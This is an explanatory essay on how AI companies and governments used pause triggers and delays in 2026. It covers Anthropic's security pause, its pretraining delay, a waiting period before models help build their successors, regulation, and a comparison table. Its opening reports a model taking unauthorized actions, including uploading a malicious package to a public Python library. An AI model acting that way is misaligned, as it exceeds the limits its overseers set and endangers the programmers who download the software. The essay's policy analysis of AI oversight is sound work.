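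Anthropic had accidents too, including one in which a model uploaded a malicious package to the public library where Python programmers download software, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. In response to such incidents, Anthropic paused some training. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, gave security tasks to researchers who normally train new models, and stopped developing new product features.

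Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. These criteria set the conditions for ending the pause, as a trigger sets the conditions for starting one. They also made it harder for managers to bring people back early just because a product was late.

Amodei announced Anthropic's next delay on 30 November. The company had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. He said that the delay of at least six weeks was meant to hold the company to "a higher standard of safety" and was not a response to any particular incident, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Rojas (2026) reported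 in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical employees moved from work on more capable models to projects that included alignment.

Amodei did not say that the policy required the six-week delay, which came 20 days after Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold and 11 days after its shares began trading. The share sale had raised $81 billion, so the company could easily afford to wait. Its first policy had promised to keep that kind of financial reserve for such a delay.

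Amodei also introduced a 14-day waiting period, during which Anthropic will not use a new model to improve its successors. This rule is set in advance but unconditional, and the company can continue research with its older models.

### How much time the delays gain

The AI Futures Project's median estimate, given earlier, is that the announced six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of its length. Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates the effect, but a small effect isn't surprising, because research continues while the big training run is on hold.

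The waiting period gains much more time, about two to four weeks if Anthropic applies it to every new model until AI surpasses human experts. Its effect accumulates because each generation of models helps to build the next. But Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment, and most of the benefit disappears if the company drops the rule after one model. Lifland also values the waiting period as practice.

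Gan's scenario gives a rough idea of what two or three days might be worth. A month's pause at the start of that scenario, with ordinary safety research, cuts the cumulative hazard by 0.117. At that rate, two and a half days would cut it by about 0.01, which would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 74.8 percent. This comparison is generous in one way, because Anthropic's capabilities research hasn't stopped.

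The calculation is also unfair because it leaves out what the reassigned employees achieve. If 100 people spend six weeks on alignment and security, they do about 11 person-years of work. They might fix a weakness that would otherwise have let someone steal the next model, and that fix would be worth far more than two days. Amodei said the purpose was to improve security and alignment, so the delay should be judged mainly by whether it does, which nobody outside the company can yet tell.

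### What governments did

Laws have so far done little to create a conditional pause. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, set duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Colorado also postponed its AI Act, which was originally due to take effect in February 2026. Both delays are further examples of lawmakers postponing rules as their start dates approach. They are weaker evidence about pauses, because the postponed rules cover how people use AI in particular decisions and would not have stopped anyone from training a stronger model.

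The American government moved much faster when it used a power it already had. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. Officials can evidently act quickly against a single company, but they had not published in advance what would trigger such an order. The order also applied to models already on the market, so Anthropic could continue developing new ones.

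The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, encourages them to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. This could make a future trigger more reliable, because outsiders would see more of the evidence. The accord doesn't limit the speed of development or set out a response if the evaluators find something alarming.

Amodei now wants a law that would go further. His essay proposes risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of development. One proposal would block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. This conditional pause closely resembles the promise that Anthropic withdrew in February. The two positions are consistent, since Anthropic objected to stopping alone, and a law would also stop its American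 rivals, though not developers in China.

Amodei also proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help improve its successors, which a government agency could extend substantially. The basic wait would be unconditional, like Anthropic's own, but an extension that depended on test results would work as a conditional pause. Extending a delay might be easier than imposing a new one, because the agency would only have to keep a restraint in place while it examined the evidence.

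Lifland supports letting the government block dangerous training, but expects disputes over individual decisions because nobody can assess the risks precisely. The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, which officials could measure more easily than safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass rules stricter than federal ones. But he considers even the standards that Anthropic presents as an example "woefully inadequate".

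### Which options companies and governments used

The table classifies a case as "exercised" if someone used a right to stop, "lapsed" if a promise or rule was dropped or postponed before anyone had to act on it, and "never held" if the arrangement gave nobody a new right or duty to stop.

| Case | Trigger set in advance? | Who decided? | Main cost | Option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards, May 2025 | Yes | Anthropic | Building and running the safeguards | Pause not needed |
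| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Yes | Anthropic | Some lost trust | Lapsed, February 2026 |
| AI-research threshold, November 2026 | Yes | Anthropic | Security work and outside review | Never held, except under the two remaining conditions |
| OpenAI's August pause | Partly | OpenAI | Two weeks of some training, longer for the largest run | Exercised |
| OpenAI's September pause | No | OpenAI | Further lost training time | Exercised |
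| Anthropic's security pause | No | Anthropic | Delayed products and some training | Exercised in part |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | No | Anthropic | At least six weeks for one model | Exercised |
| 14-day waiting period | Yes, for every model | Anthropic | Slower use of new models in research | Unconditional delay |
| June withdrawal | No published trigger | US government | 19 days without two models | Exercised, on release only |
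| EU and Colorado laws | Yes, by date | Legislators | Longer wait for protection | Lapsed for now |
| White House accord | No | Government and companies | Access for evaluators | Never held |

In 2026, the companies acted better than a reader of their policies might have expected. Karnofsky had doubted that such policies would make a company slow down significantly by itself, and he may still be right, but two companies stopped some of their training though no law or agreement required it. They seem to have responded more readily to visible accidents than to test scores. An accident is hard to dispute, and a company that has just had one may lose customers or face new regulation if it carries on as before.

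This is little comfort if the first serious accident is irreversible. People could detect and repair the harm from the break-in at Hugging Face. A conditional pause is supposed to stop development before a harm that they can't repair, and nobody has yet stopped frontier training for long because of a warning alone. The pretraining delay comes closest, since no incident prompted it, but Anthropic chose the length itself and could have chosen not to delay at all.

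We also can't tell from the record how often a company would comply with a pause trigger when complying is difficult. Complying was easy in 2025 because the safeguards were ready. By the time a more difficult trigger was reached in November 2026, Anthropic had already removed most of the requirement to stop. A researcher who counted only broken promises would find none here and would miss that change.

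Anthropic may soon write a new pause trigger. Its October roadmap calls for a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The delayed pretraining run is due to start the same month. If the framework states what evidence would stop that run and who outside the company would judge that evidence, Anthropic will again have a trigger that outsiders can hold it to.
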